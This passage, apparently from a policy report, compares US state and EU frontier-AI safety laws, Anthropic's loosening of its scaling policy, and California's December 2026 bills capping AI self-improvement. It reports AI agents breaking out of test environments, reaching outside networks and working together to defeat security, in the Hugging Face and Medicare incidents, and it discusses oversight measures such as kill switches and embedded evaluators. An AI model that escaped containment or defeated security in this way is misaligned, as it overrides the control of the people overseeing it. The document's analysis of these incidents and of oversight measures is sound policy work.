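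SB 53's ban on misleading statements applies more widely than the duty to follow a framework, but the August risk report shows how hard the ban would be to enforce. A prosecutor could contrast "not yet by a factor of 2" with the private admission that the true figure might be higher. But Anthropic's central estimate was below two, and the company could argue that a claim about the speed of research is not a statement about catastrophic risk. The act also protects reasonable statements made in good faith.

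The EU Code of Practice, which Anthropic has signed, fits the case better because its loss-of-control category mentions models that improve other models. It also requires companies to act on risks they can foresee, so a finding about expected models can matter before those models exist. If faster progress undermined the reasoning in an earlier Model Report, Anthropic would have to redo the assessment, even if its competitors were less careful.

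However, the company still makes the first judgement. There also remains the legal difficulty over models that a company uses only internally, which are the ones most likely to be doing the research.

### How the pledge to pause disappeared

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a simpler rule. The company could deploy or store a model if the model was far enough below the thresholds, or if it had crossed one and the required safeguards were in place. In 2024, Anthropic described this as a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

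By early 2026, Anthropic's models were approaching its AI research threshold. The version of its framework then in force had a lower threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research work. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to make a written case that explained how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

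Two weeks later, on 24 February, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the new policy, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and more careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. The company conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen".

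The argument about competitors is serious, and METR's 2023 advice had allowed for it, provided that a developer openly admitted the danger. Anthropic met part of that condition by promising to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms. Before February, it had to wait for the required safeguards by default, although it had reserved the right to lower them if another developer crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones. Now it has to wait only under one of two market conditions. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

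The revision came less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. The act allows a developer to replace a promise to stop with a promise to explain, as long as it publishes the change within 30 days. Anthropic's own rule is slightly stricter, requiring the board's approval and publication by the day the new version takes effect.

Some frameworks let a company adjust its requirements in response to competitors without revising the framework. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows this if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. A company that uses such a clause as written is still following its framework, as the law requires. The attorney general could only argue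 that the company had not met the clause's conditions, most of which depend on the company's own judgement.

### Why a vaguer promise is safer

Lapses that Anthropic admitted in 2024 show the incentive these laws create. Its policy required tests every three months, and Anthropic finished one round three days late. It also found that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that tests in one area weren't designed to establish the promised safety margin. Anthropic published all this, judged the danger minimal, and rewrote the policy, extending the interval to six months and replacing the fixed margin with an informal estimate.

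If the same promises had been in a framework under SB 53, each lapse could have been a violation with a fine of up to $1 million, and the candid account would have been evidence for the state. A company that had promised only to test "regularly" would have had no lapses to report. The fine is small for a large developer, but an official finding that it broke a safety promise could also hurt it with customers and investors, and in lawsuits over any later harm. These risks grow as promises become more precise and checks become more likely.

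Enforcement can also encourage companies to make precise promises. Outsiders have more reason to believe a precise promise if breaking it is illegal, so a company that wants their trust gains more by making one. That benefit is largest for promises the company is sure it can keep. A developer can be nearly certain that it will publish a report every six months, but not that it will have security against foreign intelligence services by the time a model needs it. One would therefore expect companies to make firmer promises about procedures and more cautious ones about stopping.

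Anthropic's revisions since January 2026 largely follow this pattern. It dropped the general pledge to pause, and it now asks for a strong argument that the risk is low instead of setting specific lists of controls for future models. Meanwhile it promised a risk report every three to six months, a third-party review of its procedures about once a year, and public notice of every redaction. In April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand outside reviews.

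This is weak evidence that the law caused the change, because it comes from one company, which gave competition as its reason and had been loosening its promises for years. Besides the changes of 2024, in March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define in advance the tests for the next level of danger. That May it excluded more kinds of insider from the attackers its security had to withstand. OpenAI's clause about competitors also predates SB 53. The law did not stop the loosening, but we cannot tell from the record whether it contributed. Keeping the legal framework in a separate document is more suggestive of the law's influence, since it lets a company make ambitious promises elsewhere while keeping the text that a court will read cautious.

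### Pressures in the other direction

The required contents limit how vague a framework can be. SB 53 requires a developer to address thresholds and safeguards, and from January 2027 New York will require it to describe in detail how it handles them. But a developer can describe its process in detail without promising to stop. Anthropic's threshold is among the most carefully worded, with footnotes on how to calculate a doubling, yet the company's stated responses to reaching it are still mostly plans.

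Outside reviewers have criticised the substance more effectively. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's previous report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. The company had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and its argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. Illinois's audits will be narrower, covering compliance.

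So far the company has set the terms of these reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another part of the August report in October, and disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any passage. It did neither, and METR expected different terms in future. But two weeks later Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence about acceleration. Publicity restrains a company only as far as outsiders can see what it is doing. It also did not stop Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause, which the company did publicly and with a long explanation.

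The EU's criteria discourage weak promises most directly. A revised framework must still be at least state of the art, so Anthropic would have to defend a softer commitment to the AI Office on its merits. In California, publishing a justification is enough. But the AI Office will find it harder to insist on a strict promise to stop if the leading developers have all made their own promises conditional on what the others do.

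## California's December 2026 bills for state-set limits

Less than four weeks after Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, California lawmakers introduced bills that would let the state set limits on such research. Senator Josh Becker's bill would cap the computing power that companies devote to this research. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's bill would put evaluators inside the companies and let officials issue emergency orders. Senator Jerry McNerney's bill would pause the development of self-improving AI. The legislature has not yet considered the bills and may change them as heavily as it changed SB 53.

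### The audit laws and the September order

California's first step beyond SB 53 was Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, which sets up "independent verification organizations", outside bodies that assess AI models and systems for safety risks under the direction of the Government Operations Agency. They must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and be independent of the companies they assess, according to McNerney's *Legislature Approves McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The law also calls for working groups to help identify safety standards. The criteria for choosing the organisations are due by 1 May 2027, according to Moses.

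Participation is voluntary for developers. Their incentive is that if someone later sues a company over harm from its AI, an assessment under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the company's liability. A court could therefore count the assessment in the company's favour and still find it liable. From 2029, Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems to register with the state and meet rules on independence and reporting.

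SB 813 passed the Senate 37–0 and the Assembly 53–4. Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (2026) reported that Newsom had signed the audit bills by mid-September. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) counts California as the third state with such an auditing system, alongside Connecticut and Virginia.

On 18 September Newsom went further with an executive order. The preamble to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) refers to apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI products and to agents that worked, sometimes together, to defeat companies' security. Newsom told state agencies to speed up the audit laws and gave them until 16 November to make recommendations on mandatory independent verification, auditors embedded in companies, wider incident reporting, and "kill switches"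 for shutting a model down quickly. The headline of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026) mentions the kill switch.

LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) pointed out that the order revived parts of SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. That bill would have required yearly audits, the ability to shut a model down, and reports of incidents in which nobody was hurt. But Moses's summary of the order includes nothing like SB 1047's ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk.

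The state published the recommendations on 18 November, two days late. The report is 85 pages long, according to KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws*. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presented the recommendations as next steps on "mandatory safety standards and oversight". SB 53 contains no mandatory standard for how safe a model must be, so this was a change of direction for Newsom, at least in his public messaging.

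### Becker's limits on computing power

Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act deals with "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build more capable successors that can then help build even better ones. The bill would control this mainly through computing power. Companies need computing power for both experiments and training, and it is much easier to measure than a model's abilities.

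Large developers would have to publish monthly reports showing how they divide their computing power among reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. Independent evaluators would verify the figures. The reports would regularly give outsiders a measure of how much effort each company puts into making its models more capable, which SB 53 does not require anyone to disclose.

Risk mitigation will be hard to separate from commercial work. Training a model to refuse requests for weapons advice, for example, reduces a risk but also makes the product more attractive to businesses. Under the bill, the state could require a minimum share of computing power for risk mitigation, and a company close to that minimum would be tempted to count borderline work toward it. The evaluators would have to check what the computing power was used for as well as the totals.

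Published accounts of the cap differ. The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes a limit on the share of computing power a company could devote to self-improvement, and a waiting period before it could use a new model internally to train others. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services would review and adjust both every quarter. Data Governance Signal describes a broader cap on the computing used to build more capable systems, and says that the office "could" set limits after making certain findings. Both accounts could be right if the bill imposes some limits from the start and lets the office add others. But a company would have much more freedom if no cap applied until the office acted than if one applied from the first day.

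The broader version of the cap would restrict experiments that people design and run themselves, because nearly all research at an AI company aims at more capable systems. The narrower version would have to define self-improvement. If an AI agent proposes an experiment, writes the code and reads the results, and a researcher approves each step, a company could plausibly say that the researcher did the work.

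A limit on the share of chips used for self-improvement also loosens as a company grows. Suppose the state sets the limit at 20 percent and a developer has a million chips, so it may use 200,000 for self-improvement. If its computing power triples in a year, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year, it could then use 600,000. To hold the number at 200,000, officials would have to cut the limit to about 15 percent after one quarter and below 7 percent by the end of the year. The quarterly reviews would let them do this, but they would have to justify a tighter limit four times a year to an industry that opposed it.

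In Cotra's rough model of AI research, computing power for experiments matters as much as researchers' labour. To cancel a ninefold increase in labour, the state's cap would have to cut the computing power available for experiments to a ninth of what it would otherwise be. Halving it would slow progress by only about 30 percent. The real relationship is uncertain, but a mild cap would probably slow progress only slightly.

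The waiting period would affect the cycle more directly. If a company takes six months to build each model and immediately uses it to help build the next, a two-month wait could lengthen the cycle to as much as eight months, though the real delay would be shorter because staff could keep working with the previous model. Evaluators would also gain two months to test each model before it was used on the next one. Under SB 53, a company only has to describe in its framework how it reviews a model before extensive internal use, and it may start using the model the same day.

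Becker said the bill would apply to the five laboratories moving fastest, but he did not name them. He may only have been predicting which companies would meet an ordinary coverage threshold. If the law ranked companies by speed, someone would have to measure the speed of laboratories that were not yet reporting anything, and a sixth company just behind the others would not be covered.

### The findings the state would have to make

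The Office of Emergency Services could not use its powers to intervene whenever it liked. According to The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026), somebody would first have to find that AI was advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' ability to control their systems. The state would also have to consider less burdensome options, which could include agreeing an alternative with the companies. After that, the office could do four things:

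- limit the computing power used for frontier research and development;
- restrict the use of AI to automate AI research;
- require a developer to spend a set share of its computing power on reducing risks;
- delay or limit the internal deployment of new models that automate AI research.

The same article attributes the findings to lawmakers, but Data Governance Signal calls them "regulatory findings", which would more naturally come from an agency. If the legislature had to vote on every finding, the power would be too slow to address the danger, which is speed itself.

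The reported condition resembles Anthropic's threshold, since both concern the pace of progress rather than a single dangerous skill. Anthropic set its threshold at a doubling of the earlier rate, while the reported condition gives no number. The government would judge whether the reported condition had been met, whereas Anthropic decided for itself when it had met its threshold and wrote the list of what should follow.

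State officials would need good evidence for such a finding, and even METR, after weeks inside Anthropic, could give only a wide range for the acceleration. The monthly reports would show how much computing power goes into research but not how quickly the models are improving. A company that disliked a finding would probably challenge it in court, arguing that the evidence was too uncertain or that a milder measure would have been enough. The right to challenge a finding is a reasonable protection when an official can hold back a private company's research, but it could delay enforcement until the model in question had been in use for months.

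### What AB 1 would require

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, the ASSURE Act, is closer to the existing law, which it would amend. Its strictest duties would apply to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development (Bauer-Kahan, *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act*, 2026), whereas SB 53 uses a threshold of $500 million in yearly revenue. The change would bring in companies like the one in the New York section that spends $300 million on a model before it has any customers. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, also reported that the bill would cover more companies, as well as the development of models.

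Developers would have to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally as well as before releasing it. This would close a gap in SB 53, under which a developer that never assesses its internal use has no assessment to send the state. But Bauer-Kahan's summary does not mention a duty to hold the model back if the assessment goes badly, so the developer might still be free to use or release it.

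The bill would also have the state assign evaluators to work inside large developers. In Illinois, the developer chooses and hires its own auditor, who comes once a year. Under AB 1, a developer could not look for a lenient evaluator or insist on a veto over what the evaluator published, as Anthropic could have done with METR's October review. Evaluators who are there all year are also more likely to hear about incidents like the one in May, when OpenAI's staff noticed agents getting onto the internet two months before the company announced the Hugging Face break-in.

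AB 1 would widen the definition of a critical safety incident to include the losses of control that became public in 2026. Developers would have 24 hours to report one instead of 15 days, and one hour instead of 24 if lives were at imminent risk. Assuming that the deadline runs from discovery, the effect in the two best-known cases would have been quite different:

- **Hugging Face:** OpenAI connected the break-in with its own tests on 20 July and announced it on 21 July. A 24-hour rule would have gained the state almost nothing.
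- **The Medicare portal:** OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August and told Australia on 10 September. If the new definition covered this breach, California would have had a report by 13 August, about four weeks earlier, and could have passed it on.

A shorter deadline helps when a company knows about an incident and keeps quiet, but not when the company has failed to notice it. Embedded evaluators would matter more in the second case.

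The Office of Emergency Services could also issue emergency orders to contain a critical safety incident or to make a company disclose information about one. AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that officials could stop the training of a model in an emergency. Bauer-Kahan's summary does not mention training, but halting it would be an obvious way to contain a model escaping from its test environment. With this power, the office could have ordered OpenAI in July to suspend its hacking tests while somebody checked the isolation. SB 53 gives the state no such power, and its fines come only after the event.

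Finally, AB 1 would strengthen whistleblower protections, which the September 2025 amendments to SB 53 had narrowed.

### The proposed moratorium

The "temporary moratorium on self-improving artificial intelligence" that KTVU reported is in a bill by McNerney, according to The San Francisco Focal. KTVU's report caused some confusion because it appeared on the day Becker introduced a separate bill on the same subject. McNerney's second bill would have human evaluators from outside the companies monitor AI development continuously, drawn from a system that an earlier bill, almost certainly SB 813, set up. The safety standards and emergency shutdown plans that KTVU also listed are probably in one of McNerney's two bills.

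Neither outlet reports how long the pause would last, what would end it or how the bill defines self-improvement. How severe the pause would be depends on these details. A six-month ban on AI systems that train their successors with no human involvement might stop very little, because researchers still direct the work at the leading companies. A pause on any use of AI in developing AI would forbid methods that engineers at those companies use every day. If the pause ended only when evaluators were satisfied with a company's controls, rather than on a fixed date regardless of safety, it would be a conditional limit of the kind Karnofsky favoured.

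### Triggers, caps and discretion

The bills mix several kinds of rule. A capability trigger applies when a model or a company's research reaches a described level. A standing cap applies regardless of what the models can do. A discretionary power lets an official decide.

| Measure | Bill | When it would apply | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly reports on computing power | Becker | Every month | Disclosure only |
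| Limit on the share of computing power for self-improvement | Becker | All the time, with quarterly adjustments | Standing cap |
| Wait before using a new model to train others | Becker | With every new model | Standing limit on timing |
| Further limits on research, computing and internal deployment | Becker | After a finding that progress is dangerously fast | Discretionary power with a condition similar to a capability trigger |
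| Risk assessment | AB 1 | Before internal use and release | Duty to assess |
| Embedded evaluators | AB 1 | While the company is above $100 million a year in research spending | Inspection |
| Emergency orders | AB 1 | In connection with a critical safety incident | Discretionary power |
| Pause on self-improving AI | McNerney | For a limited period | Temporary ban |
| Oversight by outside evaluators | McNerney | Continuously | Inspection |

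As reported, none of the measures is a capability trigger like those in safety frameworks, which require the developer to stop if a model has a named ability, until named safeguards are ready. Becker's proposal to let the office delay the deployment of models that automate AI research comes closest, because somebody must first judge that a model has that ability. But the office would not be required to impose a delay.

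The mixture has practical advantages. Officials can use electricity bills and server logs to check compliance with a cap on computing power, without arguing over what a test score means. But a cap also burdens companies whose models are harmless, a problem that a capability trigger is meant to avoid. Discretion lets officials respond to dangers that nobody described in advance, but it makes the law's requirements harder to predict.

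### Sponsors and objections

Rob Bonta, the attorney general, sponsors Becker's bill with two advocacy groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project, which also co-sponsor AB 1. In November Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it had failed to secure and monitor its model tests. He said OpenAI later acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it had lost control of models or they had reached outside networks. Bonta thinks California has a particular responsibility because the industry is based there, and he does not expect Congress to act soon.

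CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* described the bill as setting "speed limits", and Senator Josh Becker's own announcement, *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*, called it "pacing legislation". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who now leads the research firm Guidelight AI Standards, supported the bill, arguing that using AI to train new AI speeds up the dangers along with the technology. Bauer-Kahan's more modest reason for AB 1 is that most of what the public knows about the incidents came from companies that chose to disclose them, and she does not want accountability to depend on that choice.

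The first news reports quote supporters and contain little about opponents, but several objections are predictable. Moses expects AI companies to resist any state power to shut down their models, but thinks they might accept a well-written safety requirement. They could repeat OpenAI's 2024 argument that such matters belong to the federal government, and the Trump administration is an ally. In late September, leading AI executives met President Trump and endorsed an approach that favours self-regulation, according to WilmerHale. The Justice Department has a task force that targets state AI laws, including California's.

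A company could also argue that a cap would give the lead to developers outside California's reach. Becker's approach would partly resolve this problem by binding several leading American companies at once, so none would have to slow down alone. It does not address competition from Chinese developers.

Finding enough evaluators is a more immediate difficulty. Becker's, Bauer-Kahan's and McNerney's proposals all depend on independent experts who understand frontier models, and California has not yet settled the criteria for approving its first verification organisations. Becker said the cost of independent evaluation was still being worked out.

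Some people who want stricter rules have the opposite complaint. Raemon, commenting on Moses's post, expects the next few models to be safe enough to pass any safety requirement, which would make such requirements "more like a speedbump". On this view, the state needs to slow down training directly, which favors Becker's cap or McNerney's pause over AB 1's assessments. The argument depends on the prediction that the real danger will come from later models that AI helps to build.

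### What happens next

The session's main work begins on 4 January 2027. Each bill has to pass committees and both houses before it reaches the governor, who by then will be Xavier Becerra. A bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. Moses notes that an urgency clause would bring it into force sooner but needs a two-thirds vote. In the 80-member Assembly that is 54 votes, one more than SB 813 received even though its scheme was voluntary.

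In December, Newsom said he would issue another executive order the following week highlighting the new bills, so that state agencies could "hit the ground running", KQED reported. Agencies could start recruiting technical staff and planning how to verify reports on computing power, but they would need a statute before they could cap a company's computing power or assign an evaluator to its offices.

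## The laws compared: who sets the threshold and what crossing it requires

Under the December bills, California would set its own limits. Under the six earlier regimes, developers choose their own capability thresholds, and the regimes differ mainly in what a developer must do when a model crosses one. The last column of the table uses the first section's scale, from 1 (a duty to publish a framework) to 5 (a trigger and halt set by the state).

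| Regime | Who must comply | Who sets the capability threshold | What crossing it requires | Who can order a stop | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Developer | Following the protocol; no release or ordinary use if the risk is unreasonable | A court, at the attorney general's request | Yearly outside auditor | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30%, after harm or an imminent threat | 4: ban on unreasonable risk |
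| SB 53 (in force) | Frontier developers; framework only above $500 million in revenue | Developer | Whatever the developer's framework promises | Nobody, under the act | No auditor; the state receives reports | $1 million per violation | 2: duty to follow the framework |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 text (replaced) | Developers that have spent over $100 million on training frontier models | Developer | Appropriate safeguards; no deployment that creates unreasonable risk | A court, at the attorney general's request | No auditor; officials can read the full protocol | $10 million, then $30 million | 4: ban on unreasonable risk |
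| RAISE Act, final text (from January 2027) | As in SB 53 | Developer | Whatever the developer's framework promises | Nobody, under the act | No auditor; a state office receives reports | $1 million, then $3 million | 2: duty to follow the framework |
| Illinois (framework duty from January 2028) | As in SB 53 | Developer | Whatever the developer's framework promises | Nobody, under the act | Yearly auditor hired by the developer | $1 million, then $3 million | 2: duty to follow the framework, with an audit |
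| EU Code with the AI Act (in force) | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations; the Code applies only to signatories | Developer, which must justify it to the AI Office | Not proceeding until the risk is acceptable | The Commission, which can fine a company that refuses | AI Office, and usually outside evaluators | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3: duty to judge the risk acceptable |

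The two texts with a ban based coverage on training costs, while the three current state laws apply the framework duty only to companies with high revenue. A legislature could combine a ban with a revenue test, but none has done so. The laws that require the least of a developer also apply their main duty to the fewest companies.

That gap may grow as more models exceed 10^26 operations. Only a handful did in July 2026, but analysts expected about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Many of the companies behind those models may have too little revenue to need a framework.

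Only SB 1047 combined a ban with an outside audit. New York's June text had the ban without the audit, and Illinois requires only the audit. None of the three state laws lets an official halt a dangerous model. Newsom's November proposals would give California emergency shutdown authority, according to *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

Analysts mostly describe the state laws in similar terms. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) found a focus on "transparency and reporting rather than substantive restrictions". CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reported signs of a consensus on publishing and implementing safety frameworks. MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026) correctly described the bill that Hochul signed in March as adding reporting and registration requirements, but its headline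 could mislead because the bill also repealed the ban.

AEI argued in its comparison of the three laws that mandatory transparency holds developers to their safety commitments, which is true of a company that keeps its framework unchanged but much less true of one willing to rewrite it.

The three state laws also differ in how much of each a federal standard could replace. California and New York would accept a suitable federal standard in place of their incident-reporting rules. Illinois would accept one in place of its whole act, but only if the standard also required independent audits.

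### A model that crosses the threshold too early

Suppose a developer has $20 billion in yearly revenue and a new model that took 3 × 10^26 operations and $200 million to train. All six regimes cover it. Tests show that the model crosses the developer's own threshold for biological weapons. In its framework, the developer promised not to release such a model or use it internally until certain safeguards are ready, and they are not.

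In this hypothetical, the company has also signed the EU Code and wants to sell the model in all four places, and every text in the table is in force. In reality, only SB 53 and the EU's rules are in force in December 2026.

Under SB 53, the final RAISE Act and the Illinois law, the company may not release the model or use it internally, because its framework forbids both. But it can change the framework, publish the new version with a justification, and then release the model without violating it. The Illinois auditor would then have no violation to report, and the company would owe no penalty unless it had misled people about the risk or its reasons for the change.

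The bans in SB 1047 and the June RAISE text would have applied even if the company had rewritten its framework, and the attorney general could have asked a court to block the release. The old threshold would have been good evidence for the state, because the company itself had written that a model this capable needed safeguards. The company could have replied that it had set the threshold cautiously.

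SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would also have made it harder for a developer to rewrite its protocol in a hurry. It required each protocol to describe how the developer could modify it, so a company that skipped its own procedure would have broken the protocol by changing it. New York's June text was looser about changes than the law that replaced it, because it required the developer to publish a changed protocol but set no deadline and did not require a reason.

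The EU Code also forbids the release, because the risk is unacceptable by the company's own criteria. The company could revise those criteria, but if its main competitors all required safeguards at this level of danger, it would have trouble persuading the AI Office that its new criteria were still state of the art.

Internal use is harder to settle. If the framework had restricted only releases, the three state laws would let employees start using the model the same day. The two bans covered internal use but worded the risk test differently. SB 1047 prohibited ordinary use if there was an unreasonable risk that *the model* would cause or enable a critical harm, while the June bill published by the New York State Senate prohibited a deployment if *deploying the model* would create such a risk.

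The difference could matter if the company gave the model to 200 vetted engineers on a secure network. The company could argue that this use would not help any terrorist make a weapon, which fits New York's wording well. Under California's wording, the state could answer that the model was dangerous and its safeguards were missing, although a court would probably still ask who could access it.

Under the Code, a signatory should not use the model internally either, though the AI Act's research exemption makes it uncertain whether the Commission could enforce this.

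California's SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, and SB 1047 would have had the same exception. If such a contract required the developer to deliver the model by a certain date, the developer could argue that SB 53 did not oblige it to keep its promise to wait, at least for that customer.

### The largest penalties

The figures below are maximum fines under the following assumptions. The company releases the model without changing its framework, which counts as one violation in each place. It commits a second violation by releasing an updated version, still without the safeguards. The $200 million is the average market price of the computing power, which SB 1047 used to set its fines. The EU imposes a single fine for both releases, and a euro is worth $1.15. The last column gives the maximum fine for a first violation by a developer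 with $100 million in revenue and the same model.

| Regime | $20 billion developer, first violation | $20 billion developer, both violations | $100 million developer, first violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | $20 million | $80 million | $20 million |
| SB 53 | $1 million | $2 million | None |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | $10 million | $40 million | $10 million |
| RAISE Act, final | $1 million | $4 million | None |
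| Illinois | $1 million | $4 million | None |
| EU | $600 million | $600 million | €15 million (about $17 million) |

SB 1047's first fine would have been $20 million, or 10 percent of $200 million, and its second $60 million, or 30 percent. A model that could coach people through making a weapon might well have met the imminent-threat condition on the day of release, but the company would have disputed it. The attorney general could also have sought damages, which the bill did not cap. New York's June fines would have been smaller but easier to impose.

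A company that uses one framework everywhere could break all three state laws with the same release. Crowell & Moring reported that OpenAI published a framework in 2026 designed to align with all three. From 2028, the largest combined fine for a first violation would be $3 million, which a company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about every 80 minutes.

The EU's maximum fine would be 3 percent of $20 billion, or $600 million, which is about 11 days' revenue and 200 times the combined state fines. The EU could impose it only if the release also infringed the AI Act, because breaking the Code would not be enough by itself.

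All the American figures depend on how a court counts violations. If each day on the market were a separate violation, a 30-day release would cost up to $30 million under SB 53. Under the final RAISE Act it would cost up to $88 million, with $1 million for the first day and $3 million for each of the other 29.

In New York, the company has a good argument against counting this way. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) sets a fine of $1,000 "for each day" of operating without a disclosure statement. The drafters therefore knew how to write a daily fine, but they did not write one for breaking a framework. According to the Illinois General Assembly, the Illinois bill had the same contrast before its final passage. California's SB 53 has no daily fine for comparison, so the question is more open there.

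### The same model from a smaller company

A developer with $100 million in revenue could still train this model if investors paid for it. Under SB 53, the final RAISE Act and the Illinois law, it may release the model and use it internally straight away. These laws do not require it to have a framework, or to follow one it has published voluntarily. Its remaining duties, such as publishing a basic report on the model, carry no fine for a company of its size.

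California's legislators knew about this gap. In SB 53's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), they wrote that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that more legislation may then be needed. But the model in this example is as dangerous as the larger company's, and its maker probably has fewer people to work on safeguards.

The revenue test also uses the previous calendar year's revenue. If the startup's revenue rose from $100 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027, it would not need a framework in California until January 2028. It could release several models in the meantime. A startup owned by a much larger company would be covered sooner, because the test counts affiliates' revenue.

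Neither ban had a revenue test, so both would have treated the two companies alike. The fines would have hurt the smaller one far more. SB 1047's maximum fine of $20 million is a fifth of the smaller company's yearly revenue and a thousandth of the larger company's. Legislators who want to protect startups have a reason to dislike such fines, but they could have reduced them for small companies without also allowing those companies to release a dangerous model.

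The EU has no revenue test for coverage either. A startup that has signed the Code must hold the model back, just as the larger company must. Fines are capped at 3 percent of revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of the startup's revenue is $3 million, so its cap is €15 million, or about 17 percent of its revenue. At the assumed exchange rate, the €15 million cap applies to any company with less than about $575 million in revenue.

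### Where the law supplies the "then"

Three of the six regimes themselves set the consequence of crossing a threshold. SB 1047 and the June RAISE text do this through their bans, and the EU Code does it through its rule against proceeding. Under the other three, only the developer's framework sets the consequence.

The legislatures of California and New York seem to have understood that their laws left a good deal to the companies. Both wrote into their findings that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". But neither law requires a developer to take due care when it decides whether to release a model.

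Like New York, Illinois requires a large developer to have a current disclosure statement on file before it operates a model. The developer must renew the statement every year, rather than every two years as in New York, according to the final text from the Illinois General Assembly. The developer in the example could meet this condition without having finished any of its safeguards.

Even where the law sets a consequence, it is uncertain when that consequence applies, because neither the bans nor the Code defines "unreasonable" or "acceptable" risk numerically.

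Unlike the bans, the EU's consequence is also optional in one sense, because developers choose whether to sign the Code. If the developer in the example had not signed, it would be unsettled whether Article 55 alone required it to hold the model back, and the Commission might have to request its withdrawal after release.

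## Whether the record shows that legislatures will accept capability triggers

In 2023 Karnofsky predicted that a conditional pause could win support that an immediate halt to AI development could not. Since then, three American states have enacted laws built on safety frameworks, and none has enacted a general halt. This fits his prediction but does little to confirm it, because none of the laws makes a developer stop when its model becomes dangerous unless the developer has promised to.

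### The case for triggers

The framework laws passed easily. Legislators of both parties voted for them, and nobody in the Illinois House voted against that state's bill. Most large developers already had frameworks, so the laws mainly required them to continue what they had chosen to do, and also bound competitors who might have done less. Anthropic backed SB 53, and Anthropic and OpenAI supported New York's final text.

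Triggers are also easier than a ban for a divided legislature to accept because, as Karnofsky argued, they place little burden on developers until a model becomes dangerous. A ban immediately burdens an industry that many legislators want in their state.

Proposals for outright limits have made little progress. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced a bill to stop construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law protecting the public from AI. The Senate referred the bill to a committee (U.S. Senate, 2026).

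### What legislators voted for

The laws that passed mostly require disclosure, and a developer can rewrite the framework it has to follow. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have banned releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, and New York's legislature repealed a similar ban as part of its deal with Governor Hochul. Conditional bans have therefore been no more successful than unconditional ones at becoming lasting law.

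The legislatures were more willing than the governors to accept a limit that could keep a product off the market, and majorities in California and New York voted for one. But legislators can vote for a strict bill while expecting the governor to veto or soften it, and New York's senators later voted to repeal their state's limit by the same margin.

Neither ban was a capability trigger in the strict sense, because "unreasonable risk" doesn't specify an ability or a safeguard. Under a true trigger, for example, if a model could coach a novice through making a weapon, its developer could not release it until outside testers had tried and failed to break its safeguards. No state bill that reached a governor contained such a rule.

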